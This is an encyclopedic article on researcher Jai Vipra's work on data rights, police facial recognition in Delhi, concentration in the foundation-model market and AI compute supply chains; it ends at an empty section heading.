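# The career and work of Jai Vipra, researcher on computing power and market concentration in AI

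## Jai Vipra's career and early work on data and platforms

Jai Vipra is a technology policy researcher who studies the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) and the hardware that runs it. As of December 2026, her latest public role is PhD student in the Department of Science and Technology Studies at Cornell University, according to her Bot Populi author page. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute for data and AI, says her doctoral research concerns semiconductor supply chains. She has also been a non-resident fellow of CyberBRICS, a project on digital policy in the BRICS countries at the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas, according to Scroll.in, which reprinted an essay she wrote on India's chip industry.

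Most of her work on AI is about who controls its inputs. With the economist Anton Korinek, she has written on the market for foundation models, which are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. For the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, she co-wrote a report on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, including chips, their software and data centres. A recurring worry in this work is vertical integration, in which one firm controls several stages of a supply chain, such as chips, cloud services and AI models. Before this, she spent several years working on data, platforms and police technology in India.

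### Career

Nearly all short biographies of Vipra list jobs without dates. The fullest list, on the Institute for New Economic Thinking's page *Jai Vipra*, has five past employers. Three are Indian (the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, IT for Change and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy), and the other two, the Centre for the Governance of AI and AI Now, work on AI. Dated publications show when Vipra held only some of these jobs.

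Vipra worked on the macro-finance team of the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a New Delhi research institute with close ties to India's finance ministry. The team did research for the government's Steering Committee on Fintech, which thanked her by name in its report. Her biographies do not say which years she worked there. She was publishing at IT for Change by the end of December 2018. Its page *Jai Vipra* lists a 2018 comment by her on a home ministry order of 20 December that authorised ten central agencies to intercept and decrypt information from any computer.

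She earned a Master of Public Policy at the University of Oxford in an unstated year. She already had the degree when the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal think tank in New Delhi, described her on its page *Jai Vipra* as a senior resident fellow working on the economics of platforms. Her study of policing there dates from August 2021. She still held the post in February 2022, when she and her colleague Ameen Jauhar published the commentary *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Indian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2022) in JURIST.

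The biographies give neither a date nor a job title for her time at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began in Oxford. The AI Now Institute's page *Jai Vipra* lists her as a research fellow and dates her report with Sarah Myers West to 27 September 2023. She had contributed to a comment submission by the institute on the same subject that June. The institute said she had worked in technology policy for six years, which would put her start at about 2017.

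In 2024 IT for Change published her brief on access to computing power. CyberBRICS published its page *Jai Vipra* before her doctorate, but her article *AI automation is enclosure*, which a law journal accepted in October 2024, lists a Cornell address.

### IT for Change and the Libra article

IT for Change is a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru that combines research with field projects and policy work. Its stated aim is a just digital economy and society for the global South, according to Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *IT for Change*. Anita Gurumurthy is its executive director and a founding member, and the organisation draws on Southern critiques of mainstream development, according to Internet Policy Review's *Anita Gurumurthy*.

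Critics often say that companies like Facebook and Amazon harm their users or rivals. IT for Change (2020) also criticised their effect on trade, arguing that digital value chains turn large technology companies into providers of critical infrastructure and concentrate value in a few developed economies. Because these companies can serve a country while owning little in it, developing economies gain disproportionately less from their presence than they would from a more conventional investor.

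Vipra's early pieces for the organisation were short commentaries on the news. One was about Facebook's deletion of more than 700 pages in India shortly before the country's 2019 election, most of them related to the Congress party or the BJP. Another was about Libra, a digital currency for Facebook's users around the world, which the company announced on 18 June 2019. Libra's partners included Visa, PayPal and Uber, and its value would follow a set of low-risk assets such as the dollar, the euro and the yen, as Rogers (2019) explained in *Complexity Theory*. Bot Populi, an online magazine on technology and society, published Vipra's "What's up with Libra? Everything That Should Concern Us About Facebook's New Cryptocurrency" eight days after the announcement.

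She began by distinguishing Libra from Bitcoin. A reserve of currencies would back Libra, and a single body, the Libra Association, would govern both the reserve and the technology. This was a sensible place to begin, because Bitcoin has no issuer and Libra would in effect have had one. When a currency has a governing board, people can ask the same questions they ask of a bank, such as who sits on the board, who earns the interest on the reserve, and who sees the payments.

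Others saw more promise in the plan. In Monash Lens' *Libra rising*, an academic judged its technology more secure and more open than the payment system of the Chinese app WeChat, and Facebook expected the 1.7 billion people without bank accounts to benefit most. Bentham's Gaze's *Thoughts on the Libra blockchain* (2019), published on the same day as Vipra's article, rejected that expectation and called the design too centralised and not private. Facebook never launched the currency, so neither forecast was tested.

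### Community ownership of data

The more ambitious early work is a short article with Parminder Jeet Singh, who was executive director of IT for Change for years. In *Economic Rights Over Data*, Singh and Vipra (2019) begin by observing that law and public debate treat data mainly as a matter of individual privacy. However, much of the data with commercial value is aggregated or anonymous, or describes a group. A right to privacy does little for a city's commuters when a company sells a traffic model built from their combined journeys, since the model may identify none of them.

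So Singh and Vipra proposed collective rights, under which communities would hold the primary economic rights over the data they contribute to digital platforms. A community could be a nation, city, village or neighbourhood, or a group of workers, traders or producers. Singh and Vipra considered the matter urgent because of trade law. At present whoever collects data owns it in practice, though no legislature decided this. Free trade agreements, and the e-commerce talks then under way among some members of the World Trade Organization, would commit governments to the free flow of data across borders. Singh and Vipra thought this would make the collectors' position permanent.

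The proposal conflicts with many activists' view that data should be open to all, like other knowledge. IT for Change's *Data and Digital Intelligence Commons* says that civil society often falls prey to the argument for open access, because the same argument provides the moral basis for global free flows of data. Open access most benefits those best equipped to take the data. The organisation preferred a commons with rules, based on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries.

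Governments had begun to publish AI strategies that called on companies to share data, chiefly to strengthen domestic competition. In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) argued that a company would not hand over its most valuable resource for that purpose unless the law first settled who holds which economic rights in the data.

These ideas had some influence on Indian policy. In September 2019 the electronics and information technology ministry invited IT for Change onto its committee on non-personal data, according to the organisation's *Data and the Digital Economy*. The World Economic Forum, in *Parminder Jeet Singh*, lists Singh as a member of the government's expert committee on data governance. The committee's report proposed a framework for regulating non-personal data. Nigam's *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data* found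 substantial gaps in the report's concepts but a clear intention to stop private technology companies from capturing all the value. In a Vidhi column, Nigam wanted to keep the idea of community rights despite the report's handling of it.

The main objection is that nobody can say who the community is. De Souza and Bhardwaj (2024), in *India's Conception of Community Data and Addressing Concerns for Access to Justice*, review the dispute over how a community forms and whom it represents, and treat belonging and the capacity to participate as conditions of any workable scheme. The list in Singh and Vipra's article shows the difficulty. A delivery rider in Bengaluru belongs to a trade, a neighbourhood, a city and a nation, and each could claim the same trip record. If the nation's claim prevails, the government will presumably speak for it, and a government has its own uses for data about its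 citizens.

A second line of criticism accepts the aim but rejects ownership as the means. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data*, which concerns European law, warns that new property rights would add another obstacle to access and reuse. *From property to power* points out that the major privacy laws of Europe, California, Brazil and China work through rights and accountability rather than ownership. This weakens the case for the word "ownership" more than the case for collective rights, because those laws regulate what a company may do with personal data but do not decide who profits from the aggregated data, which was Singh and Vipra's question.

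Vipra returned to the subject five years later in *AI automation is enclosure*. The paper borrows from Thomas Paine, who argued in 1797 that land originally belongs to everyone, so a landowner may keep the crop but owes everyone else a ground rent. Vipra takes AI companies' claims about their products at face value. If models can do most intellectual work, she reasons, their owners are fencing off people's ability to earn a living by thinking, and they owe compensation. She proposes a "data rent", which could take the form of a charge on each gigabyte of training data, to help pay for a universal basic income. Data is only a stand-in for intellectual capacity, but she considers it a better one than compute because nearly everybody contributes data, while a few firms and countries produce compute.

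Vipra's version avoids part of the earlier problem, because paying every person does not require anyone to decide who speaks for a village or a trade. Someone must still decide which countries' residents get paid. She names this as the article's primary limitation, because the leading AI firms are American while the low-paid workers who label their data live in the global South. She also leaves the rate of the charge to be decided politically.

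### Facial recognition in Delhi

Vipra studied the state's use of data at the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, where Jauhar and Vipra produced three working papers on facial recognition in Indian law enforcement. The first, Jauhar's *Indian Law Enforcement's Ongoing Usage of Automated Facial Recognition Tech* (2021), covers the legal and ethical risks. The second, Vidhi's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi*, is an empirical study that The Caravan dates to August 2021. It later appeared in ThePrint under Vipra's name as *Muslims more likely to be targeted by Delhi Police*.

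In the study, Vipra examined whether some parts of Delhi get more policing than others, and who lives there. She laid the population of the city's wards over a map of police station jurisdictions. She counted jurisdictions with few residents as relatively over-policed because they have more police stations per person. She then looked at the least populous fifth, 34 jurisdictions with fewer than 46,000 people each. She set aside 14 that had few civilian residents or housed government and diplomatic buildings, such as the area around Parliament Street. Nearly half of the remaining 20 had an estimated Muslim share above the city's average of 12.86%.

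Jauhar and Vipra (2022) state the premises that link this to facial recognition in *The increasing footprint of facial recognition technology in Indian law enforcement*. Citing earlier research, they say that the technology makes errors and that Delhi's police are biased against Muslims. More policing then leads to more scans, and so to more errors. If a system wrongly flags one face in a thousand, ten thousand scans in one neighbourhood will produce about ten false suspects, while a thousand scans in another will produce about one, even if the software is equally accurate for every face.

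Vipra was careful not to claim that the map proved anyone had placed police stations to watch Muslims, or that all Muslim areas were over-policed. She also tried to map closed-circuit cameras through right-to-information requests, but the police data was so incomplete that she could conclude only that the cameras were unevenly spread.

Stations per resident is a rough measure of policing, since it ignores how many officers each station has and what they do. Vipra chose it partly because the police regard stations as visible markers of authority, and partly because the data existed. The finding of "nearly half" is also hard to interpret because Vidhi's summary does not give the figure for the other four fifths. If Delhi's Muslims are clustered in a few places, most jurisdictions will fall below the city average, and nearly half is a real excess. But about half of any group of jurisdictions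 would pass the same threshold if Muslims live spread across the city. With only 20 areas left, a change in two or three of them would also alter the result. The study makes a reasonable case for expecting unequal harm but does not measure how large that harm would be.

Vipra recommended that Delhi's police stop using the technology until the public and its representatives had examined these questions. She added that an unbiased system could still damage privacy and liberty.

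The police were by then using it to make arrests. They attributed 137 of some 1,800 arrests after the Delhi riots of February 2020 to facial recognition, according to Quartz. Anushka Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told BloombergQuint that the police had reported to the high court an accuracy rate of 1–2% when using the technology to look for missing children. *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*, by Tripathi and Jain, reported that the foundation's information requests showed that the force treats a similarity above 80% as a positive match. *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), an investigation by The Wire and the Pulitzer Center, found people whom the police had arrested on the basis of facial recognition alone, without solid corroborating evidence. These cases support the worry about errors, but determining whether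 the errors fall more heavily on the neighbourhoods that Vipra identified would require figures for scans and arrests by police station.

In the JURIST commentary, Jauhar and Vipra discussed the first constitutional challenge to police use of facial recognition in India, brought by an activist in Hyderabad. The challenge relied on the Supreme Court's test that an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The two welcomed the case but thought it missed a practical problem: India's evidence law had provisions for electronic records but none that clearly covered an algorithm's match between two faces. Police could therefore gather identifications that a court might not accept.

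The third working paper was about the companies that supply the police. Jauhar and Vipra argued that venture-backed companies can discount facial recognition and push it on police forces, so that the search for profit ends up steering surveillance policy. Outsiders had little chance of checking the terms. When Vidhi asked Indian states for the records, most replied that they had no official documents on the systems and had held no formal bidding.

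## Whether the market for AI models tends towards monopoly

Vipra's main work on the economics of AI is an argument about monopoly, which she has made twice with Korinek, of the University of Virginia. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) made the argument for the Brookings Institution in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of most rivals. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) revised it for the National Bureau of Economic Research fourteen months later, after many other labs had caught up. The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version under the same title (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) in volume 40, issue 121, pages 225 to 256. A Winter Fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI supported Vipra's part in the work.

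In 2023, Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for frontier foundation models, the most capable ones at a given time, tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several could. They expected plenty of competition among weaker models.

### The argument of 2023

A developer pays much of the cost of a model before selling anything. It has to buy compute and data and hire researchers, and Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Adapting the finished model to a particular use, or fine-tuning it, costs much less, partly because business customers often supply their own data. Answering one more query costs very little. The result is economies of scale, a fall in the average cost of each unit as a firm produces more units. If F is the fixed cost of training, q the number of answers sold and c the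 cost of running the model for one answer, then:

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose, using made-up figures, that training a model costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent. A firm that sells one billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents, including 10 cents for training. At ten billion answers, the average falls to 2 cents. If two firms split those ten billion answers equally, each must train its own model, so the average rises to 3 cents and the total cost of serving the market rises from $200 million to $300 million.

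Vipra and Korinek accept that, judged on cost alone, a single producer would be efficient, but they object that it would also have a great deal of market power.

The case for a natural monopoly is strong only while training costs are large compared with sales. In a market of 100 billion answers, one firm would spend $1.1 billion and two firms would spend $1.2 billion between them, so the second firm would add only 9% to the total.

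Other features of the business favour large, early firms. One model can plan holidays and check computer code, so a single company can do both for less than two specialised companies could. Economists call this an economy of scope, and it leaves newcomers fewer niches in which to start small. Data, compute and skilled engineers are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek cited forecasts that developers would use up the good public text on the internet, which would help companies with private stores of email, video and documents. Developers can make up for a lack of real data by generating artificial data, but that takes more compute, which was expensive and in short supply. Engineers need years of experience to build a frontier model, so a new firm has to hire them away from the leaders at a premium.

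Early firms can secure these inputs first, but Vipra and Korinek were more cautious about the advantage of being early. They expected a leader to stay ahead only if it kept spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. For example, Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI had commercial success with it before Google did.

Vipra and Korinek proposed that competition authorities keep the market contestable, which means easy enough to enter that the threat of new firms restrains the existing ones. Authorities could stop harmful acquisitions of start-ups, collect cost data to discourage selling below cost, and limit contracts that keep engineers from joining a rival. As a last resort, they could break companies up by function. Because a contestable market might still have only one or two leaders, Vipra and Korinek also wanted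 regulators to treat those leaders somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on safety, reliability, disclosure and equal access, and perhaps a licence to operate. They considered price caps, but doubted that a regulator could work out a lab's true costs while those costs were changing so quickly.

These two parts can work against each other. Much of the cost of following rules is fixed, so utility-style regulation adds to F and makes entry harder. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge the problem and ask competition authorities to compensate for it. The threat of entry also restrains a monopolist less when a failed entrant cannot get its money back, and a lab cannot resell a training run that produced a mediocre model.

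### The Google memo and the revision of 2024

A well-known leaked memo had already argued for the opposing view. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and according to Fortune (2023) its author was the senior Google engineer Luke Sernau. Sernau thought neither company had a moat, an investor's term for a lasting defence against competitors. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it on laptops. One adaptation, Vicuna, cost $300 to train, and its makers rated it about equal to Google's chatbot Bard. Another, Koala, cost $100, and in more than half of comparisons users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau reasoned that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

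Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, as did Vipra and Korinek. They cited research showing that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitate it well on common questions but lack its breadth. I add that the low prices in the memo are mostly for fine-tuning a model that Meta had already paid to train.

Cheap fine-tuning does not remove the fixed cost of training the underlying models, so it threatens the leading labs only if someone keeps paying that cost and giving the models away. Meta had its own reasons to do so, since it earns its money from advertising and had entered the market late.

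Korinek and Vipra presented a draft of their paper in April 2024. *AI monopolies*, the summary of that draft published by the journal Economic Policy, describes a possible future in which one or two providers control a significant portion of the economy. By November, Korinek and Vipra were describing "fierce competition". They counted 16 labs with models above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place among labs within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter the market.

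The leaderboard uses a version of the Elo ratings familiar from chess. If model A leads model B by Δ points, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model had 1340 points and Google DeepMind's had 1303, which gave OpenAI's model about a 55.3% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Anthropic's model was 54 points behind OpenAI's, which gave OpenAI's a 57.7% chance. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes.

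The ratings make the gap look smaller than it was. The original GPT-4 had 1186 points, so by the same formula OpenAI's newest model, after nearly eighteen months of improvements, would beat it only about 71% of the time. A lead of 37 points is about a quarter of the points gained over that period, or roughly four months' work. Users' ordinary requests may also be a poor test of how models perform on the difficult tasks businesses pay most for.

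Prices are better evidence. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra called this close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. In the earlier illustration, that price would be one cent per answer, and no firm would recover its $100 million.

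### Market tipping and vertical integration

Korinek and Vipra wrote that there would be little reason for concern if competition stayed this fierce, but they doubted that it would. Digital platforms had also begun with many entrants and years of losses, until a few survivors dominated their markets and raised their profits. This process is called market tipping, and so many firms enter a market where nobody makes money because they hope to be the survivor.

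Korinek and Vipra compared the forces that tip the markets for AI models and platforms towards monopoly. AI models have economies of scale and scope at least as large as those of platforms, and their users are also slow to switch. Network effects are weaker, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. User data helps a lab improve its model, but it is not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can catch up if extra data soon loses its value.

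Korinek and Vipra also described a force towards monopoly that platforms lack. A lab with a better model can use it to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster than its rivals. If progress does not become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows with each round. This is the most serious route to monopoly in either version, because it does not depend on how many firms the market can support today. The leader must keep its best tools to itself for long enough, so Korinek and Vipra suggested giving outsiders quick access to those tools and requiring labs to share research results.

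Rising costs could cause a shake-out even without this loop. Spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, and Korinek and Vipra thought the trend might lead to models costing a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The projection depends heavily on the starting cost. They put the compute cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023, which would grow to about $350 billion by 2030. The summary of their April draft gave $650 million for Gemini, which would grow to about $1.7 trillion. They also noted that the market was growing, and that nobody knew whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

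Korinek and Vipra also worried about vertical integration. A company that controls chips, cloud services or data can deny them to rival labs, and a lab can favour its own products over those of businesses that build on its model. At the time, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. OpenAI had given a few companies, including Stripe and Duolingo, access to GPT-4 before their competitors. Korinek and Vipra accept that integration can also lower prices, because a combined firm does not add a separate profit margin at each stage.

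The 2024 version has a milder diagnosis and milder remedies. It keeps the proposals for merger control, equal access and common technical standards that make switching easier, but drops those for price caps, licences and break-ups. The abstract in Economic Policy still describes natural monopoly as a possible future outcome.

### Competition and safety

More competition is not always better in this market, because AI models can harm people who never bought them. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek accepted that rival labs might skimp on safety research to release models sooner. They wrote that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition. A few developers are also easier to monitor than many. Open models make control even harder. Researchers had used Meta's published weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to devise attacks that also worked on closed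 chatbots.

But a monopoly also creates dangers. If businesses across the economy rely on one model, an error or a successful attack affects all of them at once, and the owner can ruin a customer by withdrawing access. High profits could pay for faster development of dangerous capabilities, and for lobbying that makes the company more likely to shape the rules meant to restrain it. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that the heads of Google and OpenAI were asking for regulation that smaller firms would find harder to afford.

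Having fewer labs looks safer if a government can hold a dominant lab to its promises, but the case for concentration is weak if the lab can capture its regulator. Vipra and Korinek wanted both a contestable market and strict safety standards, and asked competition authorities to explain which safety agreements between rivals are legal. In 2024 they put more weight on safety, writing that competition might have to give way if the risks became severe enough.

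Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 shows how hard it is to have both safety and fair competition. The company limited access to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* observed that such a restriction can give the chosen companies an undue advantage. Vipra and Korinek had made the same complaint about early access to GPT-4, but this time the lab had a safety reason for restricting access.

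### The market in 2026

The OECD's economists counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers at what they call the economic frontier rose from two to eight, and most stayed there for no more than a few months. This frontier consists of the best models available at each price, so it can include cheap and fairly weak models, and the eight developers don't necessarily all have models as good as the best. The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it.

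Prices have fallen too. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that the average price per token, the small unit of text by which labs charge, fell a further 21% in a single month. A customer's total bill may still rise, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots do.

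Market shares are less reassuring. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together received 69% of spending on generative AI. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported in *2026* (2026) that three labs now receive 69% of what businesses spend on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Anthropic leads in direct business purchases of access to models through an API, the interface that lets software use them. Other surveys rank the firms differently. Kharazian used payment records from the company Ramp to count the businesses that pay each lab, and some pay more than one. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reported on 162 businesses that named their main platform for building agents.

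| Measure in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business API spending (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of businesses paying the lab (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Share naming it as main agent platform (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

No firm has a monopoly on any of these measures, and OpenAI's early lead did not protect it from Anthropic. But API spending has become more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. For these three labs alone, the sum rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models have equal scores. A third firm may be joining them. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, rose by 2.2 percentage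 points in October to 6.3%. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI with an immense advantage in compute, so its rise suggests that the market is open to very rich entrants rather than to entrants in general.

Open models have not taken over as Sernau expected. Their share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending fell to 4%. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article on the Menlo figures, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Many businesses evidently still find closed models worth more than five times the price, which suggests that open models lag on the work those businesses value most. Vipra and Korinek were right to expect low prices behind the frontier, but even there one Chinese model family, Kimi, takes 61% of spending on open models, while Meta, which Sernau had called the one clear winner, takes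 7%.

The labs have also moved into their customers' markets, as Vipra and Korinek feared. Menlo estimates that sales of the labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, giving the labs about 70% of the market for AI coding products. Sales of independent coding products nearly tripled to $10 billion over the same period, so the labs have not shut them out so far.

It is still unclear whether sales can keep up with the cost of development. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year on using AI, 5.4 times as much as a year earlier, and that the industry earns $1.70 for every dollar it spends on developing models. If training costs kept tripling each year, the market grew faster than they did, which should have made room for more firms, but the leaders' share still rose. A likely reason is that businesses pay for the best model, so a bigger market encourages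 the leading labs to spend more on quality and makes it harder for others to match them.

That $1.70 is revenue, and the labs must also pay to run their models. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and still made enormous losses. Growth may also be slowing, since AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65% in October. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. If sales do not grow enough to pay for them, the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra described could begin with firms that now appear to be winning.

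## The AI Now report and the case for separating chips, cloud and models

The labs' huge compute commitments pay for a supply chain that Vipra studied in 2023 for the AI Now Institute. *Computational Power and AI*, by Vipra and Myers West, followed that chain from chip design to data centres and found one company, or a handful, in control of its key points. It recommended structural separation, a rule that bars a firm in one stage of a supply chain from owning a business in another.

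The work began with a submission to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, which had asked for comments on the cloud industry. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, submitted on 21 June, Vipra and Myers West (2023) asked the agency to "explore structural interventions" against the largest cloud companies and their AI models. Vipra and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, cited a 2019 article on separating platforms from commerce by Lina Khan, who by then chaired the FTC. In the September report, they turned this general request into a list of specific separations.

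The report is a primer with about 200 footnotes. Vipra and Myers West drew on news reports, company statements and technical papers and gathered no new data, so the accuracy of their figures depends on other people's estimates. For example, they put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million in June and about $50 million in September because they had switched to a different estimate.

A week after publication, Vipra explained in DFD's *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks* why regulators were looking at compute first. Regulators could understand compute more easily than data, because outsiders can rarely see how AI firms use data. The shortage of advanced chips also made compute the most urgent constraint.

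### The supply chain in 2023

AI developers mostly train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations at once. In 2023 only Nvidia, AMD and Intel designed competitive GPUs, and Vipra and Myers West judged Nvidia to be at least a year ahead of its competitors. Using older chips cost more overall, since by one 2020 estimate the latest AI chips were 33 times as cost-effective.

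Nvidia's best chip at the time was the H100, and a server with eight of them cost $300,000 to $400,000. Nvidia advertised that the H100 trained models nine times as fast as its previous chip, the A100. The AI company MosaicML measured a factor of 2.3, which Vipra and Myers West describe as "somewhat lower", though it is only about a quarter of Nvidia's figure. AMD and Intel already had chips that reportedly beat the A100, so their hardware may have been about half as fast as the H100 rather than a ninth as fast.

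Software gave Nvidia more lasting protection. Programmers use its CUDA software to run general calculations on its GPUs, and over the years they have built many libraries of ready-made code around it. A lab that switches to AMD has to rewrite code, find engineers with different skills and do without some of those libraries, even if the new chip is just as fast. Because AMD's chips have fewer customers, programmers have less reason to write software for them. Rivals had begun to weaken Nvidia's hold by 2023. OpenAI had released an open-source alternative called Triton, but it ran only on Nvidia's chips. Meta's PyTorch worked with many kinds of chip without getting the best performance from any of them, and MosaicML's software had brought AMD's chips close to Nvidia's performance.

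Nvidia does not make its own chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made both Nvidia's and AMD's best chips, so it could decide whose orders came first. TSMC in turn depended on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. Vipra and Myers West cited estimates that fabrication costs were growing by 11% a year and design costs by 24%, while chip sales grew by only 7%. Over ten years at those rates, relative to sales, fabrication costs would rise by 44% and design costs would more than quadruple. They warned that even a monopolist might soon not recover its costs, although faster growth in sales would ease the problem.

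Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. Of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, only about 325 to 1,400 could house an AI supercomputer. In the first quarter of 2023, Amazon had 32% of the cloud market, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%. These shares cover all cloud spending, including ordinary storage and business software, so they only indirectly measure who controlled the computers that trained AI models.

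### How control of one stage gives power over the next

A company with a scarce input can ask for more than money in return. OpenAI began as a non-profit and took outside investment largely because it could not afford enough compute. Microsoft invested $10 billion, became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained the right to sell its cloud customers access to OpenAI's models. The deal gave Microsoft a large customer for its data centres and a product that attracted other customers. In June Vipra and Myers West suggested that the two companies might have structured the deal to avoid the disclosure that US law requires for mergers. They based this on press commentary about the deal's unusual form, not on evidence of what the companies intended.

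Nvidia used its chips to influence the cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were designing their own chips, and Nvidia reportedly gave its largest allocations of H100s to smaller cloud companies that weren't designing any. One of them was CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, which got early access in November 2022. Nvidia then invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which went on to borrow $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as security. Microsoft needed more GPUs to serve OpenAI, so it agreed to rent them from CoreWeave in a deal that could be worth billions.

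Vipra and Myers West told the FTC that Nvidia's allocation of chips could be anti-competitive. The allocation put companies trying to compete with Nvidia at a disadvantage, but it also helped a new competitor to the three big cloud companies. Those three still received H100s, so they probably faced delays and higher costs rather than exclusion.

### The remedies

Vipra and Myers West proposed three separations. First, cloud companies would stop designing chips, because a customer who adapts its software to one provider's chips finds it hard to leave. Some AI companies already hesitated to use such chips for this reason. Second, Nvidia would give up CUDA, or regulators would require some interoperability between hardware and software, so that developers could switch more easily. Third, cloud companies would stop developing AI models, because they compete with the labs that rent their computers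 and can keep the best chips for themselves in a shortage.

Vipra and Myers West expected two further benefits from separating models and cloud. Cloud companies would have no reason to rush models to market to protect their position, and regulators could see more easily who was responsible for a model's safety, design and data. Both benefits are uncertain, because independent labs also race each other, and a company that runs both the model and the data centre can't shift blame for failures to a separate provider.

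The report also recommends nondiscrimination duties like those of a common carrier, such as a railway, which must serve all customers on equal terms. These duties could help where separation would achieve nothing, as with TSMC. It makes chips that other companies design, so it is already separate from its customers, and its power comes from a lack of rivals.

Merger control would prevent new combinations. The model was the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose designs many central processors use. The agency sued partly because it feared that Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology, and the companies gave up the deal in February 2022. Vipra and Myers West wanted similar scrutiny of purchases of AI companies by large technology firms and by Nvidia.

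Vipra and Myers West also propose banning noncompete agreements so that engineers can move to rivals, because companies need skilled engineers to get the most out of expensive chips. Vipra and Korinek likewise favour letting engineers move. To reduce the advantage that cloud companies get from their private data, Vipra and Myers West propose limits on collecting personal data and reusing it to train models. They cite the FTC's case over Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, in which the agency rejected product improvement as an excuse for keeping improperly obtained data.

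### Separation and utility regulation

In the same month, Vipra and Korinek proposed utility-style regulation, which governs how a dominant company treats its customers, whereas separation limits which businesses a company may own. Governments can use both. The European Union, for example, separates electricity grids from power generation and also regulates what the grids charge. For AI, the Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* proposes both breaking up monopolistic companies and regulating cloud computing as a utility.

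The two papers differ more in how they rank remedies. Vipra and Korinek also discussed stopping cloud providers from investing in model developers, but they treated breaking up AI companies as a last resort, while Vipra and Myers West put separation at the top of their list.

The remedies can still interfere with each other, because separation may cut off funding for models. In 2023 cloud companies were helping to pay the fixed cost of training. Besides Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Google had put $300 million into Anthropic, and Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in it. If regulators had banned such investments, the labs would have needed other backers, probably on worse terms, and fewer might have reached the frontier. The market for models would then have been more concentrated, which would have strengthened the case for utility regulation.

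### The case against separation

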